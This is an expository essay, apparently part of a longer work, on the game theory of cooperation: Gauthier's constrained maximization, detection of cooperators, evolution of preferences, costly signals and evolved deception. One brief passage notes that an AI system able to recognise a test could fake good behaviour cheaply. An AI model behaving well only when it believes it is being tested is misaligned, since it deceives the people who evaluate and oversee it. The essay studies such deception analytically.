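Gauthier accepted that straightforward maximizers would do better if dispositions were opaque. He thought that real people are translucent, so that others can judge their disposition by "more than mere guesswork", though without certainty. How much more depends on the payoffs and on how many constrained maximizers there are. He scaled the payoffs so that a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. His other symbols are:

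- u″ is the payoff to each player when both cooperate, and u′ the payoff when neither does, with 1 > u″ > u′ > 0.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward maximizer, who does recognise it and exploits it.

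Everyone starts from u′, the payoff without cooperation. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ when it meets its own kind and they recognise each other, and it loses u′ when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. So

constrained maximizers earn u′ + r·p(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)·q·u′,

straightforward maximizers earn u′ + r·q(1 − u′).

The first amount is larger when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / (r(u″ − u′)),

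which is the condition Gauthier printed. Solved for the population share, it becomes

r > q·u′ / (p(u″ − u′) − q(1 − 2u′)),

provided the denominator is positive. To apply this to the donation game, add c to every payoff and divide by b + c. Then u′ is c/(b + c) and u″ is b/(b + c), the terms u″ − u′ and 1 − 2u′ are equal, and the right-hand side reduces to qc/((b − c)(p − q)). This is the general formula for x*. In the running example u′ is 1/4 and u″ is 3/4.

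Gauthier illustrated the condition with u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, which corresponds to a donation game where the benefit is twice the cost. In a population split evenly between the types, p must then be more than three times q. Constrained maximizers would meet this condition if they cooperated in two thirds of their encounters with each other and were exploited in one fifth of their encounters with the other type. At those rates, they need to make up 43% of the population, or 21% in the running example, where help is worth more.

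The condition is much stricter than "more than mere guesswork". An agent that helps 60% of cooperators and 50% of defectors does better than guessing, but its ratio of p to q is only 1.2. The running example requires a ratio of 1.5, and Gauthier's own payoffs require 2, even when everyone else is a constrained maximizer. His argument therefore needs translucency, and a small amount is not enough.

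### Mistakes between cooperators

Gauthier's formula omits the case where two constrained maximizers meet and only one recognises the other. The one who recognises its partner cooperates while the other defects, so a constrained maximizer can unintentionally exploit another. Franssen (1994) repaired the argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* by including such cases.

How much the repair matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose each conditional cooperator recognises another 90% of the time, independently of whether the other recognises it. Both then help in 81% of meetings and exactly one helps in 18%. In the running example, a one-sided meeting gives 3 to one agent and −1 to the other. That averages 1 each, compared with 0 if neither helped, so one-sided meetings raise conditional cooperators' average earnings. If conditional cooperators also mistake one defector in ten for one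 of their own type, Gauthier's formula with p = 0.81 gives a threshold share of 7%, and counting one-sided meetings lowers it to about 6%. The general formula already counts them, because it defines p as the chance that one agent helps, whatever the other does.

In prisoner's dilemmas where u′ is above 1/2, mutual defection is closer to the best outcome than to the worst. When only one agent cooperates, the pair is then worse off on average than if both had defected, so the threshold is higher than Gauthier's formula gives.

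### Who is choosing?

Franssen's more damaging objection was that Gauthier's reasoning, even in its repaired form, covers only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The newcomer can take r as given because nobody else is choosing a disposition. If two rational actors are both choosing, each needs to know what the other will choose, and Franssen concluded that both would choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

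A small calculation in the running example shows where the difficulty comes from. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the first agent's average earnings are:

| First agent chooses to be | Second is a conditional cooperator | Second is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional cooperator | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| A defector | 0.6 | 0 |

Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, as in the stag hunt, so the payoffs allow both to end up as defectors. An agent should choose to be a conditional cooperator if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will do the same. This is the 17% threshold share again, applied to a belief about one partner. But a rational agent can't simply look up the chance that a rational partner will cooperate conditionally, because it depends on what the partner believes about the agent.

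This weakens his claim about rationality much more than the calculation about populations, because replicator dynamics already assumes rule-followers of the kind Franssen described. Both readings are useful for AI agents. A firm that releases one agent into an existing market is in the newcomer's position, while several large developers choosing at once would be in the situation shown in the table above.

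### Does a good disposition justify the act?

Other philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka, doubted that it is rational to behave like a constrained maximizer, even if it is rational to become one. Gauthier discussed the problem through a case from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen at different times, and each could use the other's help. The first farmer promises to return the favour, and the second helps because the promise is believable. Once the first farmer's crop is in, returning the help takes a day's work and brings nothing. The first farmer has already benefited from being disposed to keep the promise, so it is unclear why keeping it would be rational.

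Gauthier replied that the farmer could not have promised sincerely if he expected that keeping the promise would be irrational. Because the farmer was translucent, his insincerity would have shown, and he would have received no help. People who judge each act separately therefore do worse by their own standard than people who judge whole plans. Gauthier proposed that an act is rational if it belongs to a plan that was worth adopting.

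Critics answer that this shows only that the farmer needs to believe keeping the promise will be rational, and a false belief would have worked just as well. Parfit illustrated the general point with a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

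The threshold share depends on whether agents keep the disposition when they have to act, not on who wins this argument. An agent that recalculates just before acting, and refuses to cooperate whenever that benefits it, is a defector even if it sincerely meant to cooperate at first, and a partner that could read it well would treat it as one. The dispute matters for calculating agents because a capable one may work out the critics' reasoning for itself.

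### Danielson's programs

A program can follow a rule without needing an argument that the rule is rational. The philosopher Peter Danielson used this in *Artificial Morality* (1992), writing Gauthier's characters as short computer programs and having them play one another. The programs could test how a partner would respond before committing to a move, so their dispositions were close to transparent.

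Gauthier does not specify how to treat a partner that helps everybody, but the programs had to. Danielson's conditional cooperator helps any player that will help it, including unconditional cooperators. A rival program, the reciprocal cooperator, helps a partner only if the partner's help depends on receiving help in return. It cooperates with conditional cooperators and its own kind, refuses to help defectors, and accepts help from unconditional cooperators without returning it.

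In the running example, the reciprocal cooperator earns 3 from an unconditional cooperator where the conditional cooperator earns 2, and the two programs earn the same from everyone else. If one agent in ten is an unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal cooperator earns 0.1 more per meeting on average. Gauthier preferred constrained to straightforward maximization because it earns more, and the same reasoning favors reciprocal cooperation over both. This is awkward for a theory meant to ground morality in self-interest, because the reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators, the most generous players in the population.

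This exploitation also helps keep defectors out. Unconditional cooperators lose 1 each time they meet a reciprocal cooperator, so they can't become more common by drift and let defectors invade, as they can among tit-for-tat agents. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, reciprocal cooperators no longer have the advantage they got from exploiting them.

### Paying to look

Gauthier treated p and q as fixed facts about people, but the economist Robert Frank let them depend on effort. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987) and the book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he proposed that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people cooperate and also show in the face and voice, in ways that are hard, though perhaps not impossible, to fake. Reading these signs takes effort, so cooperators have to decide whether it is worthwhile.

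For a simplified version using the running example, suppose that agents meet at random and that checking a partner always reveals its type but lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator that checks gains 2 when it meets another cooperator and loses 0.25 on every check, so it earns 2x − 0.25 on average. One that helps without checking earns 3x − 1. Defectors earn nothing if all cooperators check and 3x if none do.

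| Share of cooperators | Cooperator that checks | Cooperator that helps without checking | Defector, if cooperators do whatever pays them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 | between 0 and 2.25 |
| 90% | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.70 |

When fewer than 12.5% of agents are cooperators, they meet each other too rarely to gain back what they lose by checking, and they die out. Between 12.5% and 75%, cooperators check everyone, defectors get nothing, and the share of cooperators grows. Above 75%, defectors are so rare that checking loses more than it saves, so cooperators stop checking. Defectors can then exploit them, and the share of cooperators falls back to 75%. At 75%, everyone earns 1.25 on average if four in nine cooperators check and the other five help without checking.

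If checking a partner reduces an agent's payoff by k, the lower limit in this example is k/2 and the upper limit is 1 − k, so a smaller k widens the range in both directions. At k = 0.01, cooperators can spread from 0.5% of the population and settle at 99%. Once k passes two thirds, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and cooperation can't last from any starting point. Some defectors remain even when k is very small, because without them no agent would have a reason to check.

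The resting point at 75% assumes that cooperators look at the current mix to decide whether to check. If checking is instead a fixed habit that spreads only by replicator dynamics, defectors take over under the same payoffs. While defectors are rare, cooperators that don't check replace those that do. Defectors then multiply, checking comes back too late, and the swings in the mix grow with each cycle.

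In Frank's own model, cooperators who scrutinize others can seek each other out instead of being matched at random. In his book, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earns 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Scrutiny reduces a player's payoff by 1. Cooperators who scrutinize therefore earn 4 − 1 = 3 however rare they are, which is more than the defectors' 2, so the model has no lower threshold and cooperators spread from any share. The upper limit is also 75%, because a cooperator who doesn't check earns 4x when the share of cooperators is x, and this reaches 3 when x is 0.75. The 12.5% minimum in the simplified version thus results from random matching, and agents that can turn down a partner and look for another need far fewer of their own kind.

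### How well people read strangers

Gauthier's and Frank's arguments both depend on people being able to tell cooperators from defectors before dealing with them. Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Each person then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. The 99 participants made 198 predictions.

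About 74% of the choices were to cooperate. Partners whom participants expected to cooperate did so 81% of the time, and partners whom they expected to defect did so 57% of the time, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%. Participants' predictions were right about 76% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had predicted cooperation every time, but that strategy would have identified no defectors.

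If an agent helps exactly those partners it expects to cooperate, these results imply that it would help about 89% of cooperators (p) and about 60% of defectors (q). The ratio of p to q is just under 1.5, almost exactly the ratio at which x* reaches 100% in the running example. Conditional cooperators who read each other this well would at best break even, even if nearly everyone were one. In the experiment's own game, the benefit of cooperation was only twice its cost, which requires a ratio of 2, so by this standard no share of conditional cooperators would have been enough.

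Later results are weaker on average. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more studies of this type and combined them with the original and two earlier replications. In all six, students talked for 10 to 30 minutes before a game they knew was coming. Accuracy was measured by an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a participant predicts cooperation from a cooperator by the odds of predicting it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means no ability to tell them apart. The pooled estimate was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. One of the three new studies found no ability, while the highest ratio of the three, 4.0, came from a study in which players would learn each other's decisions. Following earlier practice, the analysis left out people who announced that they would defect, whose partners always believed them. The estimate therefore covers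 only defectors who kept quiet or lied.

Gauthier's illustrative rates imply an odds ratio of at least 8. An odds ratio alone doesn't determine p and q, because a trusting reader and a suspicious one can be equally good at telling dispositions apart. The table below gives the threshold for the running example, using the pooled estimate and assuming that it stays the same however much evidence the reader demands.

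| Helps this share of defectors (q) | Helps this share of cooperators (p) | p/q | Threshold share x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 1.28 | none |
| 39% | 58% | 1.5 | 100% |
| 20% | 35% | 1.77 | 65% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.95 | 52% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.16 | 43% |

A threshold exists for readers with this ability only if they are suspicious, but Sparks and colleagues found a bias towards predicting too much cooperation. Demanding more evidence helps, unlike refusing partners at random, because it screens out defectors faster than cooperators. But it also removes most of the potential gains. In the bottom row of the table, conditional cooperators need to be 43% of the population, and even if they were all of it, they would help one another in only one meeting in fifty. If the odds ratio is 1.34, the low end of the confidence interval, no degree of suspicion produces a threshold.

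These calculations treat a participant's choice as their disposition. But many people in such experiments are conditional cooperators, so a participant who defected may have been willing to cooperate but misjudged their partner. The true rates for telling dispositions apart could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for predicting choices.

The ability also seems to depend on knowing what to look for. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. About 66% of the later choices were to cooperate. Participants predicted their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. For practical purposes p equalled q, so no share of cooperators would be enough, however large the benefit. Yet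 over 90% of the participants treated both partners alike, so they did have something like a stable disposition that the conversation didn't reveal. Most of them seem to have projected their own intentions, since 87% of their predictions matched their own choices. But they chose before they predicted, and may have adjusted their predictions to fit their choices.

People can barely tell cooperators from defectors by appearance alone. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024), 300 people judged photographs of earlier players after being told that half of the faces belonged to cooperators. They recognised 53.7% of the cooperators and 47.9% of the defectors, so p = 0.537 and q = 1 − 0.479 = 0.521. A conditional cooperator that relied on such judgments could break even only if the benefit of help were about 34 times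 its cost. People can even do worse than chance. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, participants rejected intending cooperators as partners more often than intending defectors. In that case p is below q, so the more closely conditional cooperators follow their judgment, the more they lose.

When people predict cooperation better than chance, they may be judging by the player's group rather than by anything about the individual. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed players for a few seconds just before they chose in a repeated game, then asked people around the world to guess the choices. The guesses were better than chance, but people who saw a video did no better than those who saw a photograph, and neither did better than people told only whether the player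 was male or female.

A label of this kind separates p from q only as far as the groups differ in their share of cooperators. Suppose two groups of equal size contain 60% and 40% cooperators, and an agent helps everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. It then helps 60% of all cooperators and 40% of all defectors. In the running example that puts the threshold at 100%, so conditional cooperators would not gain on defectors even with a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups.

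## What happens when dispositions are hidden or faked?

Frank's cooperators could rely on a guilty face only because defectors found it hard to copy. The calculations so far have treated p and q as fixed. But a defector earns more whenever q rises, so selection should favour defectors that look like cooperators. Economists reached this problem indirectly, by asking which preferences can survive, depending on whether partners see them.

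### Preferences and earnings

Most of this work uses the indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. Each agent has preferences over the outcomes of a game and chooses the act it likes best, given what it expects its partner to do. That act may not be the one that earns it the most, but its earnings determine whether its preferences spread.

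Suppose some agents in the running example value mutual help at 1.5 on top of what it earns them. If the partner helps, such an agent gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 from helping and 3 from refusing, so it helps. If the partner refuses, the agent gets −1 from helping and 0 from refusing, so it refuses too. Such an agent is a conditional cooperator, even though it only maximises its own satisfaction. A materialist cares only about its own earnings, so it always refuses.

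In the transparent case (p = 1 and q = 0), all preferences are visible, so two agents with the taste can help each other and earn 2 each. They could also get stuck refusing each other, because each prefers to refuse a partner that refuses. Agents with the taste don't help materialists, so materialists earn 0, and the taste can spread from any initial share of the population.

If preferences are hidden, an agent can base its choice only on how often partners in general help. Suppose nine in ten agents have a taste for mutual help and help everyone, while the rest are materialists, who refuse. Refusing always earns 1 more in this game, so materialists spread. An agent with the taste keeps helping as long as at least two thirds of its partners help, because the expected bonus (1.5 times that share) then covers the cost of 1. Once materialists exceed a third of the population, all the other agents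 stop helping at the same time. From then on everyone refuses and earns 0, and selection favours neither kind, so almost two thirds of the population may still have the taste.

### Visible, hidden and half-visible preferences

The general results follow the same pattern. Ely and Yilankaya proved in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (1997; journal version 2001) that when hidden preferences evolve in this way, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can earn more by changing only its own action. Mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium of the donation game. The theorem restricts agents' actions but not their preferences, which is why the taste for mutual help could survive in the example.

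*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studies agents that interact in subgroups of a larger society. When preferences are hidden and there are many subgroups, self-interested preferences withstand small numbers of mutants in nearly every standard environment, and they win from any starting mix in a large set of environments. When preferences are visible, agents that also care about how others fare can sometimes displace self-interested ones. An earlier version of the paper adds that, in that case, self-interest may lose from any starting mix if the subgroups are large enough.

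*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) covers full, partial and no visibility of preferences in one model. When preferences are fully visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which here means that the two players could not earn more by both acting in some other, identical way. Mutual refusal is inefficient in the running example, so it is not stable. Mutants can help one another and refuse everyone else, and the existing agents cannot stop them. When preferences are invisible, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium. Every strict equilibrium, in which a player that changes its act earns less, is stable, and this includes mutual refusal.

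Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a strict equilibrium can lose its stability when agents only rarely see a partner's preferences. Suppose an agent learns its partner's preferences with certainty in one meeting out of a hundred and otherwise learns nothing. Mutants that help only partners they have identified as their own kind then have p = 0.01 and q = 0. They earn just 0.02 per meeting with each other, but they lose nothing to other agents, so their threshold share is zero.

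This depends on the evidence being conclusive. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria stay stable however often agents receive it. In the running example, an agent that gets a weak signal at every meeting might help 51% of its own kind and 50% of defectors, and no share of such agents would be enough. Occasional proof therefore helps the first cooperators in a population of defectors much more than constant weak evidence does.

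Partial visibility also destabilizes a population that already cooperates. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, find that games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable state when agents see each other's preferences in only some meetings. The running example suggests why cooperation fails. An agent that values mutual help at 1.5 will help any partner it expects to help at least two thirds of the time. A mutant that helps in 70% of its meetings can reveal this and still receive help every time, so it earns 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 while everyone else earns 2. To be safe from such mutants, agents would have to refuse any partner with the slightest chance of refusing. But once a few mutants were around, such agents would also refuse every partner whose preferences they couldn't see.

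As in the repeated game, a population without a stable state might still cooperate for long periods. Heller and Mohlin suggest that studying such cases may require a weaker criterion for stability or a model of the dynamics.

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton raise another objection to models with visible preferences. They argue that assuming agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences artificially restricts what the agents can do. A program could show one preference and act on another, and the results for visible preferences do not cover a population where that is easy.

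### Meeting one's own kind

Hidden preferences lead to mutual refusal to cooperate only if agents are paired almost at random. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey the literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and conclude that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that rare mutants almost never meet each other.

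The same economists had earlier worked out what happens when rare mutants do meet. Let σ be the degree of assortment, meaning how much likelier a helper is than a refuser to be paired with a helper. (The first section used σ for a different measure, and the value of 2 required there corresponds to an assortment of 1/3.) Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that the stable preference is a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality. An agent with this preference maximises

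(1 − σ) × what it earns given what its partner does + σ × what it would earn if its partner did the same as it does

The second term is in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle they do. An agent with σ = 0 is purely self-interested, and one with σ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

In the running example, let h be the chance that the partner helps. Helping is then worth (1 − σ)(3h − 1) + 2σ to the agent, and refusing is worth (1 − σ)3h. The difference is 3σ − 1, so the agent helps if σ is above 1/3, whatever the value of h. There is therefore no threshold share of helpers. They spread even when rare if σ is above 1/3, and decline even when nearly everyone is a helper if it is below. For other donation games, the condition for helping is σ > c/b.

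This preference resists invasion by rare mutants. A mutant that tries a new act meets another mutant with probability σ and a member of the existing population otherwise. Its average earnings therefore equal the sum that the existing agents already maximise, so no new act can earn more.

Agents of this kind can't read anyone and treat all partners alike. Conditional cooperators that can read their partners a little need less assortment. Repeating the calculation with the rates p and q shows that they can spread from any share in the running example if

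σ > q/(2p + q).

At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, an assortment of 25% is now enough, whereas random pairing required a share of 100%. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, about 5% is enough. At p = 1 and q = 0.1, the required assortment is 1/21, the same value that a small cluster of tit-for-tat agents needed in ten-round encounters.

Assortment requires agents to deal with their own kind more often than outsiders deal with that kind, for example because a firm's agents mostly trade among themselves. A large market share does not create assortment by itself. If 80% of agents run on one model family and agents meet at random, both members and outsiders meet that family about 80% of the time.

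In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann (2023) let the weight on the Kantian term evolve gradually and compare hidden with visible preferences. Each individual in their model interacts with one neighbour, and offspring either stay put or move away. Assortment therefore comes from relatedness, the chance that two neighbours belong to the same line of descent.

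When preferences are hidden, the weight tends to settle at relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. When individuals can see each other's preferences but can't adjust their own to them, the weight depends on the details of the interaction and on how the population reproduces and migrates. When individuals can both see and adjust, they become fully Kantian towards their own type. Towards other types, they use the weight that would be stable in a well-mixed population with visible preferences.

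In the running example, an individual that could see its partner's type and adjust would always help its own type and refuse materialists, because a materialist refuses however generous its partner looks. That makes it a conditional cooperator with p = 1 and q = 0. An individual that sees its partner's type but acts the same way regardless gains nothing from seeing it. But the required weight of 1/3 doesn't transfer directly to this model, because Alger and Lehmann apply the weights to numbers of descendants rather than earnings in the game, and the offspring of neighbours may compete for the same places.

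### The secret handshake

Agents can also make their dispositions visible by sending a signal. The economist Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) considers games with several stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others. Suppose a population is stuck in a worse outcome, and a mutant appears that sends a signal and looks for the same signal in its partners. Sending the signal does not lower its payoff. The mutant treats partners without the signal just as everyone else does, so it loses nothing to them, but it plays for the better outcome with partners that send it. Robson called this the secret handshake. The signal does not use up any rounds of the game, unlike the opening moves that Knight and colleagues' strategies used to recognise their own copies.

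In a stag hunt, the handshake sustains cooperation permanently, because an agent that copied the signal would meet partners ready to hunt stag and would do best by joining them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the handshake also produces cooperation at first, but that cooperation doesn't last.

In the running example, a population made up only of silent defectors earns 0. Signalling cooperators help partners that send the signal and refuse the rest. If a few of them join and make up a share s of the population, they earn 2s on average, while the defectors still earn 0. Because the signalling cooperators have p = 1 and q = 0, they take over from any starting share, and the population's average earnings rise towards 2.

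A defector that fakes the signal earns 3 per meeting with signalling cooperators, who earn 2 from each other. Every agent now sends the signal, so p and q are both 1, and the conditional cooperators cooperate with everyone under the same rule as before. They die out, as unconditional cooperators do among defectors, and the fakers then earn 0 from each other.

Cooperation returns if mutants appear with a new signal that the fakers don't send. Heller and Mohlin note in their review of this literature that this handshake can fail when the existing population already uses every available signal, because the newcomers then have no way to recognise each other. But an old signal may become available again. Once it stops bringing the fakers any help, they gain nothing by sending it and may stop by chance. Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya (2001) analysed such cycles in a prisoner's dilemma where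 signals have no direct effect on payoffs and players care only about their material payoffs.

Under replicator dynamics, signalling cooperators take about six times as long to grow from 1% of the population to 99% as fakers then take to do the same, because a rare cooperator hardly ever meets another one to help, while a rare faker profits from nearly everyone it meets. A usable signal also has to appear each time before cooperation spreads, so periods of cooperation could be short compared with the periods of defection around them. How short depends on how often new signals and new fakers arise.

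### What a fake has to cost

A signal can last if it is expensive to copy. The cooperators in Frank's model paid to scrutinise their partners, but here it is the defector that pays. Suppose a faker spends m per encounter on looking like a conditional cooperator and succeeds completely, so that conditional cooperators help it with probability p, just as they help each other. In a population of these two types, where x is the share of conditional cooperators,

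conditional cooperators earn x·p(b − c) − (1 − x)·p·c,

fakers earn x·p·b − m.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves m − pc. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more than fakers only if

m > pc,

and their share makes no difference. Nor does the benefit b, because both types receive the same amount of help. The faker's only advantage is that it gives none, which saves it pc per meeting on average, and its disguise has to cost more than it saves. With p = 0.9 in the running example, m must exceed 0.9. If the signal is also costly for genuine cooperators, m stands for the extra amount that fakers pay.

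Many fakes are imperfect. Let f be the probability that a conditional cooperator helps a faker, with f below p. The share of conditional cooperators then matters again. They earn more than fakers if

x > (fc − m) / ((b − c)(p − f)).

This is the general threshold formula with f in place of q and the cost of the fake subtracted from the numerator. The table gives the required share in the running example when p = 0.9.

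| Fakers receive help in | m = 0 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.4 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of meetings | none | none | none | any share |
| 60% of meetings | 100% | 67% | 33% | any share |
| 30% of meetings | 25% | 8% | any share | any share |

"None" means no share is enough. A moderate cost has no effect against a perfect fake, but it greatly lowers the threshold against a poor one. Conditional cooperators must beat the fakers and also exceed their ordinary threshold against undisguised defectors.

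A software agent can copy a signal made only of words with almost no effort, so m is close to zero. The same would be true of good behaviour in a test if an AI system could recognise the test.

### Deceivers that can fall back on honesty

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each agent in their model has a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some probability of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about the deceiver's intentions. In all other meetings, both agents see each other's preferences accurately.

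The result depends on the "effective cost of deception", which is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the probability that it deceives an agent of the lowest level. If several levels of sophistication are possible, the lowest ratio counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable only if this ratio is at least the gain from defecting on a cooperator. In the running example, that gain is 1. Deception that costs 0.4 and works half the time has an effective cost of 0.8, so cooperation isn't stable.

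The condition resembles m > pc, since both require the cost to exceed a saving of c multiplied by a probability. But the probabilities refer to different things, and Heller and Mohlin's deceiver is more dangerous than a fixed faker because it knows whether its deception has worked and can cooperate when it hasn't. In a population of cooperators that earn 2 each, the deceiver earns 3 half the time and 2 the other half, minus a deception cost of 0.4, for an average of 2.1. A fixed faker with the same cost and success rate earns 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.1, so it would die out. A deceiver therefore loses little from a failed attempt if it can still pass as an ordinary partner afterwards.

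In a stable cooperative population, every agent has the lowest level of sophistication. When everyone acts alike, the ability to deceive or to detect deception brings no benefit and lowers an agent's payoff, so agents without it do better. Cooperation then lasts only if the ability to deceive these unguarded agents lowers a deceiver's payoff by more than the deception raises it. If the reduction is small enough, cooperation is no longer stable. Defection isn't stable either, because agents of equal sophistication can still recognise and help one another. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and a less cooperative mix of more and less sophisticated agents.

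They deliberately model an extreme form of deception, in which a victim believes any story, even one about an act that nobody in the population ever performs. They expect stable cooperation to survive weaker deception. Their more fragile assumption is that agents see each other's preferences perfectly whenever nobody deceives. If agents sometimes fail to see even an honest partner's preferences, the result about half-visible preferences applies, and mutual cooperation isn't stable however much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff.

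### When cooperators learn to spot deceivers

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses a simpler model with fixed strategies. The population contains conditional cooperators, honest defectors and tactical deceivers, which always defect but give up some payoff to conceal it. The paper's illustrations use b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, half the values in the running example, so the results carry over once every payoff is doubled. Conditional cooperators always help each other and help honest defectors in 20% of their interactions.

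Suppose concealment fools a conditional cooperator 80% of the time. With ordinary mistakes included, deceivers receive help in 84% of interactions with cooperators. A rare deceiver then earns 2.52 minus the cost of deception, compared with 2 for everyone else, so deceivers invade if that cost is below 0.52. If concealment works only half the time, deceivers receive help in 60% of interactions and earn at most 1.8, so they can't invade.

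Deceivers that do invade replace the conditional cooperators completely and then have nobody left to deceive. Honest defectors then replace the deceivers, whose payoffs are now lower because of the effort they put into concealment. A later observer would see only honest defectors and no sign that deception had ended cooperation.

Deceivers can last only if they become less effective as they spread. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators might learn to spot deception by encountering it more often. They model this by setting the chance of being fooled to one minus the deceivers' share, so the first deceiver fools everyone and deception stops working once it is the norm. Rare deceivers can then always invade, but they no longer drive out the cooperators if deception is costly enough.

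In the running example, with a deception cost of 0.5, the population settles at 75% conditional cooperators and 25% deceivers. Every agent earns 1.3, compared with 2 under full cooperation, and a rare honest defector would earn only 0.45. With a deception cost of 0.3, deceivers make up about 40% of the population and every agent earns about 0.94. McNally and Jackson also found that deceivers can undermine their own position by becoming so common that honest defectors can invade and cooperation collapses.

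McNally and Jackson tested one implication of the model, that species which cooperate in more ways should deceive more, on 24 non-human primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 for whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise the young of others, and compared the scores with published reports of tactical deception. Even after allowing for brain structure and how much each species had been studied, they found higher rates of reported deception in more cooperative species. But almost all these reports were anecdotes rather than systematic observations, and they treat the result as initial support rather than a decisive test. The data also can't show that cooperation came first, or that deception made any of these species less cooperative.

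## Can records of past behaviour replace knowledge of dispositions?

A disguise undermines cooperation when a defector gives up less to disguise itself than it would by helping. A record of past help is hard to fake, because an agent has to help others to get one. Agents that consult such records can also judge a stranger before helping it, whereas tit-for-tat has to risk helping first. In what biologists call indirect reciprocity, an agent helps partners whose records show that they have helped others, and third parties later help that agent in turn.

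### How often agents must know the record

Suppose a conditional cooperator knows its partner's record with probability k. It refuses partners that it knows to be defectors and helps everyone else. It therefore always helps its own kind, so p = 1, and it helps a defector only when it doesn't know the record, so q = 1 − k. The general formula for the threshold share becomes

x* = c(1 − k) / (k(b − c)).

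This is below 100% only if k is greater than c/b, which is one third in the running example. Nowak and Sigmund derived this condition in 1998, and *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) restates it as a benefit-to-cost ratio greater than 1/k.

This is tit-for-tat's formula with k in place of w, so an agent that knows 90% of its partners' records faces the same 5.6% threshold as one that plays ten rounds with each partner. Records can therefore substitute for repeated meetings when agents deal with most partners only once.

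The calculation assumes that a record separates defectors from conditional cooperators without error. But conditional cooperators refuse to help defectors, so any that have met a defector also have a refusal on their record.

### Judging a refusal

The simplest rule, called image scoring, gives an agent a good reputation if it helped in its last interaction and a bad one if it refused. Suppose one agent in ten is a defector with a bad reputation, and the rest are conditional cooperators that start with good reputations and help only partners with good ones. In the first round, one conditional cooperator in ten meets a defector, refuses to help and gets a bad reputation. In the second round, others lose their good reputations by refusing to help either these agents or defectors, leaving 81% of conditional cooperators with good reputations. After seven rounds the share is below half, and it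 keeps falling towards zero. The rate p collapses with it, even though no agent's disposition has changed.

Image scoring also gives an agent no reason to help only partners in good standing, as Ohtsuki and colleagues show. If everyone sees every act in the running example, an agent earns a good reputation by helping anyone, and that reputation brings it 3 in the next round. Helping lowers its payoff by 1, so the agent does best to help defectors too. If a good reputation were worth less than 1, the agent would do best to help nobody.

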